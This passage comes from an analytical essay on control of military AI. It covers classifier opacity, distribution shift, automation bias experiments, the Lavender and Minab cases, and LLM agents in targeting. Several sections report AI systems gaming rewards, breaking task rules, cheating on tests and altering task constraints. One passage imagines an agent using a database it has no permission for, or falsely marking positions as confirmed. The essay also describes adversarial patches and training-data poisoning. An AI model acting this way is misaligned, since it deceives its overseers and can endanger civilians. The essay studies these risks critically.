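People can often predict what something will do without being able to explain it. A commuter, for example, may know that a certain train runs late without knowing why. So the opacity of learned systems does not by itself put them beyond control. Schwarz's argument works only if opacity also prevents people from foreseeing how a system will behave, or from limiting the damage when they are wrong. Whether it does depends on how engineers train and test the system, and on how closely the conditions of the war resemble those of the test.

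### Training a target classifier

For more than 25 years, researchers have tested vehicle-recognition software on MSTAR, a public set of radar pictures of ten military vehicles, among them the T-72 tank. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a modern image network on it. The steps are typical of how engineers make a target classifier:

1. People collect pictures and label each one with the correct vehicle. Shaya used 3,671 pictures for training and another 3,203 for testing.
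2. The network is a long calculation with tens of millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It turns the brightness of the pixels into ten probabilities, one for each vehicle.
3. A formula measures how wrong the probabilities are. A common choice is L = −ln p, where p is the probability for the correct vehicle. If a picture shows a T-72 and the network's figure for "T-72" is 0.2, L is 1.61. At 0.9 it is only 0.11.
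4. For every weight w, the training software calculates how L would change if w were slightly larger, and moves w a small step in the direction that reduces L. In symbols, new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step.
5. The software repeats this in small batches until it has gone through all the pictures 30 times. The engineer then freezes the weights and runs the test pictures.

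Shaya's network identified 99.1% of the test pictures correctly. No one wrote down that a T-72 has a round turret and a long gun, or checked whether the network uses either feature. Its decision rule exists only as the combined effect of all its weights.

Calling an image-recognition network "opaque" here means that nobody can tell from its weights which features of a picture decide the output. It does not mean that the network is secret or random. Anyone who has the file can read every weight, copy the network and run the same picture through it repeatedly, normally with the same result.

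Engineers can still find out a good deal by experiment. Shaya blanked out the vehicle in every picture, leaving a thin frame of ground around the edge, and trained a network on the frames alone. It named the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. Earlier researchers had traced this effect to patches of ground that appear in both the training and the test pictures. The experiment proves only that the ground gives the answer away, not that the ordinary network relies on it. An older test by Belloni and colleagues, which Shaya cites, comes closer to showing that. They took a network that scored 98% on whole pictures and removed the surroundings from its test pictures, and its accuracy fell to 33%. (Blank surroundings were also new to the network, which may account for some of the fall.)

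### Explaining, predicting and limiting

Explaining an output means saying which features of the input led to it and how. Predicting behaviour means saying beforehand how often, and in what circumstances, the system will be right. Limiting effects means keeping the consequences within bounds whatever the output is. An engineer may manage any of these without the others. For example, Shaya could predict the score on a new batch of similar MSTAR images to within about a percentage point without explaining any single answer, and a drone's fuel limits how far away it can strike, whatever its software does.

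Explanation is the hardest of the three. One common method produces a heat map of the parts of a picture that most affected the output. Heiligers and Huizing, in another study that Shaya cites, applied it to a network that scored 97.6% on MSTAR, and for six of the ten vehicles the map highlighted the surroundings. This revealed a problem that the score had not. But a heat map only shows which parts of one picture affected the output. It doesn't show which features of those parts mattered, or what the output will be for the next picture. Other researchers look inside networks for groups of numbers that correspond to recognisable ideas, but they cannot yet translate a large network into rules that an officer could check.

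Explanations can also mislead. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, points out that a system with explanations may be as opaque in practice as one without them, and that plausible explanations could give users a false sense of security. He allows that explanations might help a user who already knows the system well, and says that only experiments with real teams can settle the matter. This is a problem for NATO's principles, under which applications should be explainable. Requirements that systems be predictable and bounded are more likely to be met.

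### When the conditions change

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions of training and the conditions of use. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes several kinds. The inputs may change, as when a model trained on daytime pictures is used at night. A new type of object may appear that the model has no label for. Or the right answer may change while the inputs stay the same, a problem that a better camera would not solve. For example, a white pickup truck might belong to farmers in March and to a militia in April.

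A network can lose most of its accuracy when the terrain changes. Shaya used a newer set of radar images, showing 40 types of civilian vehicle, and trained a network only on those taken on sandstone and bare soil. It scored 96.8% on other images from the same places but 22.8% on images from factory, urban and woodland sites. Hiding the surroundings raised the lower score to 30.8%, so the background caused some of the loss, but most of it had another cause. A network that other researchers had pretrained on about 180,000 radar images did no better.

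In another of Shaya's experiments, accuracy fell more predictably. Networks trained at a single downward angle scored between 83% and 89% at that angle. Average accuracy fell to 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, to 39% at 30 degrees and to 26% at 45 degrees. A commander who knew these figures could allow for the angle, but only roughly, because accuracy at a 15-degree gap ranged from 37% to 73%.

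Adding training pictures of some vehicle types can make a network worse at recognising others. Shaya gave the network pictures of most vehicle types at the test angle but left out a few types. At a gap of 45 degrees, accuracy on the missing types was 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when the network had no pictures of any type at that angle. The network misclassified most of the missing vehicles as types that were included at that angle. If military classifiers behave the same way, an army that photographs enemy tanks from every angle but ambulances from only one could make the ambulances harder to recognise from the other angles than if it had photographed both from that one angle.

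Military pictures are also difficult for civilian detection software. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of publicly available detectors on video from test sites in France and Norway. The researchers work for research institutes and defence companies in several European countries. The best detector scored 29.3 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed objects and false alarms. Extra training on civilian drone footage raised the best score on aerial pictures from 18.7 to 27.1, but made the detectors worse on ground-level pictures. Some errors were harmless, such as a box around a tank that left out the gun barrel. The researchers conclude that training on military pictures is still crucial. They did not test detectors with that training, so the scores are weak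 evidence of how well the detectors that armies use would perform.

A 2026 report by ARI, an American advocacy group that wants Congress to require a minimum time for human decisions before lethal attacks, describes one case from operations. Project Maven's software had been trained on pictures from the American war in Afghanistan, and it proved of little use for tracking refugees when Russia invaded Ukraine. Maven's operators had satellites photograph Ukraine and added the new pictures to the training data. ARI takes this as evidence that a system in a new setting gives confident wrong answers that neither it nor its operator can flag at the time. The case only partly supports that claim, since people did notice the failure and correct it. But they were tracking refugees and had time to do so, which a crew under fire might not.

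Software can sometimes flag inputs that it may not handle reliably. *An Open-Source Two-Stage Computer Vision Pipeline for Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification* (2026) describes a program that withholds an answer when its confidence is low. It did so for 2.4% of minivans in familiar footage and 25.0% in unfamiliar footage, though the samples were small. Engineers can also correct for a change in conditions that they have measured. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) used data from one period of self-driving tests to estimate performance in two later periods. After correction for changes in routes and traffic, the estimates were within 1% of the true values. This method needs data from the new conditions, which an army may not have at the start of a war.

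### When an enemy wants the software to fail

Printed patterns can interfere with an object detector. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) designed a pattern on a computer, printed it at poster size and laid it on the roof of a car. In aerial pictures, the detector's score for the presence of an object fell to between 20% and 34% of its usual value. Woo and Lee had full knowledge of the detector, which was an old model. An enemy would rarely know as much about a secret detector.

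Physical tests have given mixed results. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, limited their patterns to colours that a particular printer could reproduce. Their test with printed decals detected no effect, but it was too small to rule one out. It showed only that the success rate was below 13.3%, which is consistent with the 12.1% they had predicted from simulation.

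Both experiments tested patterns that hide a vehicle. Armies have always hidden vehicles, and a detector that misses a tank does not itself kill anyone. A pattern that made a bus look like a tank would be far worse, but neither team tested one. ARI also warns that an enemy could tamper with the training pictures, so that the system gives wrong results even when it works exactly as it was trained to.

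Deception can make a system's average error rate misleading, which matters more than any single trick. If a classifier fails on one picture in a thousand, it will fail about that often when the pictures arise by chance, but an enemy who learns what such a picture looks like can cause the failure every day.

### When the goal misses its purpose

Engineers train many systems by giving a program points, or rewards, for results and adjusting it to collect more. In *reward hacking*, the program finds a way to collect points that the designers did not intend. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a drone that earns points for radio coverage by hovering near its users while its battery runs dangerously low. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the fault may lie in how points are awarded or in an environment that leaves a loophole. Shaya's classifier has a related problem. Training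 reduced its error on the labels, and relying on the ground around the vehicle was an effective way to do that.

The measured rates of reward hacking come mostly from language models doing computer tasks. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), they ranged from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. A sibling of DeepSeek-R1-Zero that lacked the same training by reward had a rate of 0.6%, which *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) treats as suggestive evidence that such training encourages the behaviour. Ambiguous instructions also seem to encourage it, since three commercial coding agents in *EvilGenie* (2025) cheated far more often on ambiguous problems. Rates from different tests cannot be pooled, and *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found that a model's record in one setting did not predict its behaviour in another. These tests show that reward hacking occurs and that its rate varies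 widely, but none involved a military task, so they do not show how often it would occur in an operations room.

### What a clean test record proves

Testing is how people predict what they cannot explain, and simple arithmetic shows how far it can take them. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants to claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p needs that chance to be no more than 5%:

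(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 if one trial fails. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) gives the example of a program for translating engineering requirements that succeeded in all 604 cases, which puts its failure rate below about 0.5%. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a system meets the one-in-a-billion standard engineers sometimes set for critical systems would take three billion runs without a failure.

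A defence ministry could run the 3,000 trials needed to show an error rate of 1 in 1,000, but that rate may not be good enough. Suppose a munition searches a town of 20,000 people for armed men, and ten residents are armed. Suppose also that its software recognises all ten but mistakes one unarmed person in 1,000 for an armed one. If the camera films everybody once, the software will mark about 30 people, of whom about 20 are unarmed. A munition that dives at one of the 30 at random will hit an unarmed person about two times out of three. Reducing the expected number of mistakes to one would require an error rate of about 1 in 20,000, and showing that would take some 60,000 trials without an error.

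Those trials must also be independent and representative. Three thousand consecutive frames from one flight over one village are closer to a single trial than to 3,000, because each frame is nearly a copy of the last. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that engineers' existing test cases often do not match the mix of conditions in which people will use the system, and that collecting labelled cases takes a long time. Even the calculation for three billion runs assumes that the tester knows this mix exactly, which nobody does for a war that has not started.

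The bound therefore stops holding when conditions change. Shaya's network would have passed a respectable test on sandstone, but the result would not have predicted how it performed in a factory yard. The bound also stops holding when somebody updates the software, because new weights make a new system, which may fail in different places. *AI Assurance* (2026) warns business users that a system may pass today and fail tomorrow because its provider has changed the model without announcing it. The American memorandum of June 2026 calls for contract terms that stop suppliers from materially altering a system in government use, which would at least help to keep the tested version in service. But an army also wants rapid updates when the enemy changes tactics, and every update requires new tests.

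An enemy undermines the bound in a way that more testing cannot fix. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) explains that a stricter test changes only the evidence for certification and cannot constrain an intervention that begins after the tester stops monitoring the system. Continued monitoring helps, as does restricting what anyone can do to the system afterwards.

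*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) describes another remedy, an onboard monitor that stores the certified limits and triggers a safe fallback when conditions move outside them. The obvious fallback for a loitering munition is not to attack, but holding fire may be the most dangerous thing a ship's missile defence could do. Someone also has to test whether the monitor recognises unfamiliar conditions.

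### Language models and agents on military networks

Unlike the classifiers above, general-purpose language models have no fixed list of possible answers. ARI cites press reports that Anthropic's Claude, embedded in the Maven software, supported American operations against Iran in 2026. A model like this can summarise intelligence, rank targets or draft an order. It accepts any request a person can put into words, so it is hard to say what a representative sample of requests would be. According to *AI Assurance*, even the same evaluation of the same system can return different scores on different days.

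An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as search, a database or a command line. If each step is right 99.9% of the time and errors are independent, a 100-step task still has about a 10% chance of at least one error.

Frontier agents also sometimes act outside the limits of their task. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, two older models tried to change a task's constraints so that they could complete it. Some newer models still break the rules of their tasks. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) asked agents to improve other models and counted rule violations. GLM-5.2 broke the rules 1.6 times per run and Kimi K3 0.8 times, almost always by writing training examples from the test questions, while two GPT models had rates of 0.3 and 0.1. No agent cheated on a mathematics test where this method was not available. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) recorded suspect behaviour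 on 18 of its 20 programming tasks, though some of it looked more like ordinary engineering. It also reports that recent Claude models no longer show the problem that earlier users had complained about.

So developers can reduce this behaviour, but a buyer cannot assume they have done so for a task nobody has tested. For example, if a staff officer asks for a list of confirmed enemy positions by noon, an agent that behaves this way might complete the list from a database it has no permission to use, or mark doubtful positions as confirmed.

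Wood recommends fixing limits on weapons in advance, and administrators can do the same for an agent. They can restrict which files it can access, let it read but not write, and keep it off any network that carries orders to weapons. Software limits are weaker than the limit set by a weapon's fuel tank if an agent can probe them for gaps, while a physical limit such as a missing network cable is stronger. Neither kind limits what happens when a person reads the agent's list and acts on it.

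### Drugs, dogs and subordinates

People already rely on many things they cannot explain. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without a settled account of how it works. They can still control its use because trials showed which doses help, blood tests show when a patient has too much, and they can stop the treatment. Similarly, a commander cannot see into her sergeant's mind, but she knows what he has done on exercises, sets limits in his orders, and relieves him if he proves unfit.

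Wood develops a comparison between opaque military systems and the dogs that soldiers take into combat. A handler cannot say how the dog reaches its decisions, but she has trained with it and can often tell when it is about to misbehave. He wants operators to become handlers of their systems. They would take part from the training stage, learn what data the engineers used, try to trick or break the system, and stay with it through deployment and repair. In the field they would decide whether it was safe to let the system act, and they would answer for the result. He thinks operators need familiarity with the system rather than transparency, although he concedes that accurate prediction also takes some technical knowledge.

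In Computer Weekly's *Military AI caught in tension between speed and control*, Keith Dear of the technology company Fujitsu argues that an army can test an AI against the laws of war just as it tests a soldier, and that if the AI does better, it becomes unethical not to delegate to it. Schwarz, who sat on the same panel, called the tension between autonomy and human control intractable.

The comparison holds on the narrow point that people can control a system without being able to explain its inner workings. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue that a person can intervene effectively only if she understands enough to recognise when action is needed and has the means to act. A doctor who monitors lithium treatment with blood tests meets both conditions without knowing what the drug does in the brain. An officer could also meet them if she knows at which angles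 and over what terrain her classifier fails, and can avoid using it there.

The comparison with drugs is weaker in war because an enemy can study a system and look for ways to defeat it. The closest parallel in medicine is bacteria evolving resistance, and doctors do lose control of antibiotics that way. Drug companies can also run trials on patients much like those who will take the drug, while an army has to guess whom it will fight and where, and it may guess wrong.

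Recall depends on somebody noticing the harm. Gaube and colleagues count later retraining or redesign as a form of oversight, which is valuable but needs reliable reports of what went wrong. If a munition kills a plumber because the pipe he was carrying looked like a rifle, the army may record him as a fighter, and the mistake will look like a success in the data. Even an accurate report could only prevent later deaths.

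Scale is another difference, which Wood himself raises. A frightened dog makes one mistake in one place, whereas networked weapons with the same software can all make the same mistake at once. An update can also replace the system a handler has spent two years learning, which doesn't happen with a dog.

Wood also starts from the assumption that any system in use is already reliable enough for soldiers to control its effects as the law requires, and says that using a less reliable one would be impermissible. Given that assumption, opacity is not a further objection. But the dispute is about whether a particular classifier is reliable enough in a particular place, and only tests in conditions that resemble that place can show this.

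Schwarz's third premise is therefore too strong as a claim about learned systems in general. People can have a fair degree of control over a system that does a narrow task in stable conditions, if it has a long test record, software that is no longer updated and physical limits on what it can reach. They have much less control over a system that has to pick out individuals in a town it has never filmed, while an enemy tries to fool it. In such cases, the remaining safeguard in most of the frameworks is a person who reviews the system's choice before it takes effect.

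## Does a person who approves a machine's recommendation still decide?

A human reviewer can catch a system's mistakes if she has her own evidence, time to examine it and the authority to refuse, but her approval is a formality if all she has is the recommendation. Most real reviewers are probably somewhere in between, and several experiments have tried to measure how often people in that position accept bad advice.

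### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias, or relying too readily on a machine's output, leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on a bus that the software labelled a troop carrier. In an error of omission, she fails to act because the software raised no alarm.

People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting a machine's advice when it is better than their own judgement, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the American warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it. In 2003, by contrast, Patriot missile crews relied on faulty automated identification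 and shot down allied aircraft. Telling crews to trust their machines less would therefore prevent some deaths but cause others.

Reviewers may check less carefully as a system improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who concluded that people make significantly more errors of this kind when automation is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. Someone who has seen 200 correct recommendations has little reason to study the next one closely. The better system may still produce fewer mistakes overall, but the reviewer contributes less to that result than her position suggests.

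Time pressure makes checking harder. With ten seconds to answer, a person often has to choose between her own first impression and the machine's answer, with no way to find out which is right. What the software shows her also influences her decision. If she sees a name, a score and the label "fighter", she starts from the label and looks for reasons to reject it, whereas if she saw a man loading boxes into a van, she would start from what he was doing. Like the officer with the ranked households, she also never sees the people the software left out.

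### Three experiments on following advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify pictured aircraft as friendly or enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten more, with 10 or 7 seconds to answer and part of the aircraft hidden. In most of these rounds, a "team member" then offered an opinion, and the person could change their answer. The experimenters randomly described this adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in training. They also varied whether its opinion was right.

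Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's study changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the rate varied with their knowledge of the technology, from 20% among those with the least background in AI to 25% in the middle and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. People who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time on AI advice, compared with 18% of those who got every round right. Harder rounds raised the rate by about 3.5 percentage points.

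These differences are modest, and they measure reliance rather than error, so someone who switched from a wrong answer to a right one counts the same as someone who did the reverse. The study is good evidence that a person's background affects how readily she takes a machine's advice, but the headline rates do not show how often she takes advice she should have refused.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, addressed that question more directly by having a robot give random advice. In their experiments, 135 students worked with a humanoid robot in a laboratory, and 423 adults did the same task online. To make participants take the task seriously, the experimenters first showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. In each of twelve rounds, the participant saw eight aerial pictures of buildings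 for 0.65 seconds each, half with a mark for enemies and half with a mark for civilians. One picture then returned without its mark. The participant said which mark it had carried, heard the robot's opinion, answered again, and then either fired a missile or withdrew. The robot said that it could be wrong, but nobody told participants that its opinions were random.

When the robot disagreed, the students reversed their identification 58.3% of the time and the online group 67.3%. Accuracy in those rounds fell from 72.1% to 53.8% among the students, and from 65.0% to 41.3% online, which is worse than chance. The robot's appearance made little difference. People still changed their answers 65.1% of the time when a plain machine gave its opinion in a text box. They were somewhat less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian", so they kept some reluctance to kill despite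 the advice.

The participants had more reason to defer than these striking results suggest. They never learned whether an earlier answer had been right, and they could not see the marks again. The robot's behaviour did not reveal that its advice was unreliable either. An adviser who was right nine times out of ten would have disagreed with a typical student in about four rounds out of twelve, and this one disagreed in six. Someone who is unsure of her memory and thinks the robot is good at the task has a reason to switch. Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real military procedures, and that researchers should repeat the work with soldiers, police and emergency staff. The experiment mainly shows that most people defer when they have no means of checking, even after they have committed to an answer.

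Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The most informative comparison covers the easier rounds, in which people could check the advice against a guide, when the AI was wrong. After adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the predicted rate of switching to the wrong answer was 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%). Cadets also switched nearly twice as often for an adviser described as thoroughly tested as for one described as still in training, while the young members of the public switched at nearly the same rate for both.

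The experiment cannot establish that military education explains the difference between the cadets and the public, although West Point teaches every cadet about AI. The public took the test in 2022, before chatbots became common, and the cadets were already better at recognising the aircraft, with 77% right in practice against 52%. Adjusting for such differences helps but does not remove them. Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in roughly 45% of rounds, but this figure seems to include people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change, so it may not show widespread aversion to AI.

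The participants were cadets rather than serving officers, and the aircraft they identified posed no danger to them. Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and want the test repeated with sergeants and mid-career officers. Other military research relies more on what participants report. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical military decisions, several participants wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals, and none described following the robot blindly. Such statements are weaker evidence than behaviour, because a person who deferred to the machine may remember the decision as her own.

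There is also some evidence that a system can affect people's judgement after they stop using it. In one experiment in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its mistake without its help, and extended it to ambiguous cases. If the same happens in an operations room, a reviewer who has used the software for a year may know its faults better than a newcomer, but she may also make the same mistakes herself.

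### Reviewing 590 names

Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the reviewer. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 people in a district are fighters, and that a classifier is right 95% of the time about fighters and 95% of the time about civilians. It then flags:

0.95 × 100 = 95 fighters

0.05 × 9,900 = 495 civilians

Only 16% of the 590 people on the list are fighters. A reviewer who knows that the software is "95% accurate" may well assume that each person on her screen is 95% likely to be one. But 95% is the chance that the software flags a fighter. She needs the chance that a flagged person is a fighter, which is far lower because civilians outnumber fighters by 99 to 1 among the people screened.

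Now suppose reviewers reject 80% of the false flags and none of the true ones. They remove 396 civilians, which leaves 99 among the remaining 194 names. At 20 seconds a name, the review takes about 3.3 hours.

This review spares 396 people, and the reviewers plainly decide something in those cases. Yet just over half of the people they approve are civilians. To bring that share below 10%, they would have to reject 98% of the false flags. If they followed wrong advice as rarely as the cadets did in the easier rounds, about 41 civilians would stay on the list and make up 30% of it, although nothing suggests that a rate measured on aircraft shapes would apply to people. An army could measure how often its own reviewers follow wrong advice by adding known civilians to the queue, much as airports test baggage screeners with fake images of weapons.

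Spending more time on each name would probably help, and adding reviewers could prevent a delay. At ten minutes a name, one person would need 98 hours, but thirty people could finish in the same 3.3 hours.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers are equally good at catching every kind of false flag. A reviewer who looks at the same blurred picture that misled the software may make the same mistake. She would then reject the obviously false flags, such as one on a woman carrying an umbrella, but approve the one on the plumber carrying a length of pipe. Checking different evidence would help much more than reviewing the same evidence again.

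### Lavender and the choice of a threshold

The best-known allegation that soldiers have approved a machine's targets without real thought concerns Lavender, a system used by the Israeli army. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported, from interviews with intelligence officers, that Lavender had produced lists of suspected militants in Gaza and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The army denied that it used AI to identify militants and described the system as a database that helps analysts cross-check intelligence.

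Kahn and colleagues think the claim that operators had only seconds to review each name was probably wrong. Citing a Washington Post investigation of December 2024, they say the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence Israeli commanders were prepared to accept. This would clear the reviewers of rubber-stamping, but it would give more importance to the choice of confidence level, which was made before any name reached them.

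Someone has to set the score above which a classifier puts a person on the list. The next table repeats the calculation for three settings of this threshold. At the strict setting, the classifier finds fewer of the fighters but wrongly flags only 1% of civilians. At the loose setting, it finds nearly all the fighters but wrongly flags 10% of civilians. In each row, reviewers reject 80% of the false flags and none of the correct ones.

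| Threshold | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Civilians left after review | Civilian share of approved list | Review time at 20 seconds a name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 80 | 99 | 20 | 20% | 1 hour |
| As above | 95 | 495 | 99 | 51% | 3.3 hours |
| Loose | 99 | 990 | 198 | 67% | 6 hours |

The reviewers are equally careful in every row, but the number of civilians they approve varies tenfold. Moving from the loose setting to the strict one spares 178 civilians but leaves 19 more fighters off the list. Whoever sets the threshold decides whether that trade is acceptable, without reviewing any individual.

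If the Post's account is right, human judgment governed Lavender's use at the level of policy. That would satisfy a framework that requires only human judgment over how and when to use force, and might satisfy Wood, who wants people involved in setting the rules. It would not satisfy Article 36, which wants the person who approves an attack to know why a particular man was identified as a target. Kahn and colleagues add that if standing procedures tell soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the cause of a bad strike is an organisational decision rather than one operator's bias.

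### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, at the start of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. The Pentagon had not released its inquiry by late September 2026. Most of what is public about it comes from a Bloomberg report that month, for which more than two dozen current and former officials spoke anonymously, so the findings below are the officials' version.

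The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and the main American targeting database still listed the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. Commercial satellite images showed that by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base, and a 2018 image showed a football pitch and playground markings. Some American analysts noticed the changes in 2019, but they recorded them in a system that was not connected to the targeting database.

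US Central Command used Palantir's Maven Smart System to prepare its target lists. Work that had taken staff hours in earlier conflicts took minutes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, and American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Pentagon had cut the teams that assess the danger to civilians, and no member of those teams looked at the Minab site. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, officials said that some personnel relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software was to blame.

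The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided on the strike by itself, and that the head of Central Command has said people kept the final authority over what to attack and when. The NDTV article, which uses "killer AI" in a heading, goes beyond the evidence. People made the original error and failed to correct it. Similar errors have occurred without machine learning. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because of a targeting mistake that the intelligence databases failed to catch.

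If the officials are right, AI contributed in two ways. It allowed the staff to prepare targets faster than they could examine them, and it led some of them to think the software had checked something it had not. The second is an error of omission. They took the absence of a warning from Maven about the school's walls or football pitch as a sign that the record was sound, rather than following bad advice from it. Palantir has since added a function that reviews the underlying intelligence again and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that it had already found some anomalies. This suggests that the check some users had counted on was technically possible but not yet in the product.

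The experiments described above cannot show how common such errors are. Kahn and colleagues point out that their design captures only errors of commission, because people could not correct anything until they had received advice. In Minab, spending a few minutes on a recent satellite picture might have helped, but looking longer at the same database entry would not have.

### Agents that build the picture

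At Minab, people had at least compiled the faulty record, and other people could have corrected it. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) considers what happens when an AI agent also gathers and interprets the evidence. She focuses on agents based on large language models that do data fusion, combining reports from many sensors and sources into a single picture. She says there is no public evidence that current systems such as Lattice, the defence company Anduril's battle-management software, use such agents for data fusion. But the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for agents in battle management and decision support, and a Pentagon unit has offered a $100 million prize for software that would let people direct autonomous vehicles in plain language.

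Davidovic gives the example of a commander who thinks a hostage is in one of several trucks and asks the agent to find out which. Older software could do this only if someone had programmed the goal beforehand. Davidovic names four features that let an agent do it without that programming. It takes the *initiative*, for instance by sending another drone when a camera's view is poor, and it judges when to ask a person. It *interprets* conflicting evidence, so it may conclude that a radar reading of 45 miles an hour and a camera estimate of 38 come from the same truck. It *pursues goals* by breaking the request into smaller tasks and reordering them as things change. It also has a *dynamic memory*, so what happened with a similar truck last week may change how much confidence it requires today.

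Davidovic argues that each of these features moves a judgement from a person to the machine. By the time the commander sees one truck marked on a map, the agent has settled which sensors to rely on, what counts as a match and how much doubt is tolerable. In her view, human judgement must at least be part of the explanation of why this target was hit and not another, though people need not make every such choice. She thinks approval at the end fails even this test, and compares the commander to a prosecutor. A police officer tells the prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor then charges an innocent man. The officer's omission explains that charge far better than the prosecutor's signature does.

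Davidovic also considers whether human judgement could enter when engineers design and test the agent, or when people monitor it. Engineers do exercise judgement, but she doubts that their intentions could explain a particular strike, because the agent rewrites its plan as circumstances change. She argues that the agent processes too much, too unpredictably, for anyone to monitor it without the help of another AI. The person would then be judging whether that second system was working properly, not judging the target. This is plausible, but she argues it from how such agents work and offers no experiment.

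The obvious objection is that commanders have always relied on filtered evidence. An intelligence staff reads thousands of reports and briefs the general on a handful, yet nobody concludes that the general has stopped deciding. Davidovic's analogy is open to this objection because her police officer is human. If his omission explains the wrongful charge, then the filtering explains the outcome and the signer's decision does not, whether a human or a machine does the filtering.

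She could answer that the officer's judgement still explains the outcome in the police case, whereas nobody has judged that an agent should drop the alibi. That is a real difference, but it doesn't settle how much a commander loses by relying on an agent instead of a staff. That seems to depend on how well the commander can question each of them. She can ask a staff officer what he left out. He may also tell her, unasked, that something about the site bothers him, and he knows that he may have to account for it later. An agent can also list what it left out, but a plausible explanation from a machine may not match how it reached its result. An agent is easier to examine than a person in one respect, because an engineer can put the alibi back, run the agent again and see whether the recommendation changes. Davidovic recommends checks of this kind, along with some fixed rules that the language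 model does not interpret.

Targeting also takes fewer people than it once did. Kahn and colleagues report that the 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with twenty people instead of more than two thousand. If many of those two thousand sifted intelligence, then most of the people who might have noticed a playground are no longer there. Even a large staff doesn't guarantee that targeting officers will learn what analysts notice. The analysts who noticed the changes at Minab recorded them where no targeting officer would look.

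The argument from precedent is a good answer to the claim that filtering alone ends human decision, but it is a weaker defence of agents that choose the evidence for a commander who has no other source. Davidovic's minimum standard is also easier to meet than she allows. A commander who refuses a strike because a recent photograph contradicts the agent's account has made a judgement that explains the outcome. Setting a strict threshold is also a judgement, and it partly explains why each name is on the list. Davidovic accepts that human engagement can reduce the dangers of ordinary object recognition, and this concession covers the review of 590 names. Her case is strongest against a commander who sees only what the agent has selected and has no practical way to examine the underlying evidence.

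### Making the reviewer independent

Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Romeo and Conti, who found that the most effective designs against automation bias make people engage critically with an output and verify it for themselves. Explanations can backfire, as Wood also warned. Simplistic or demanding ones can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

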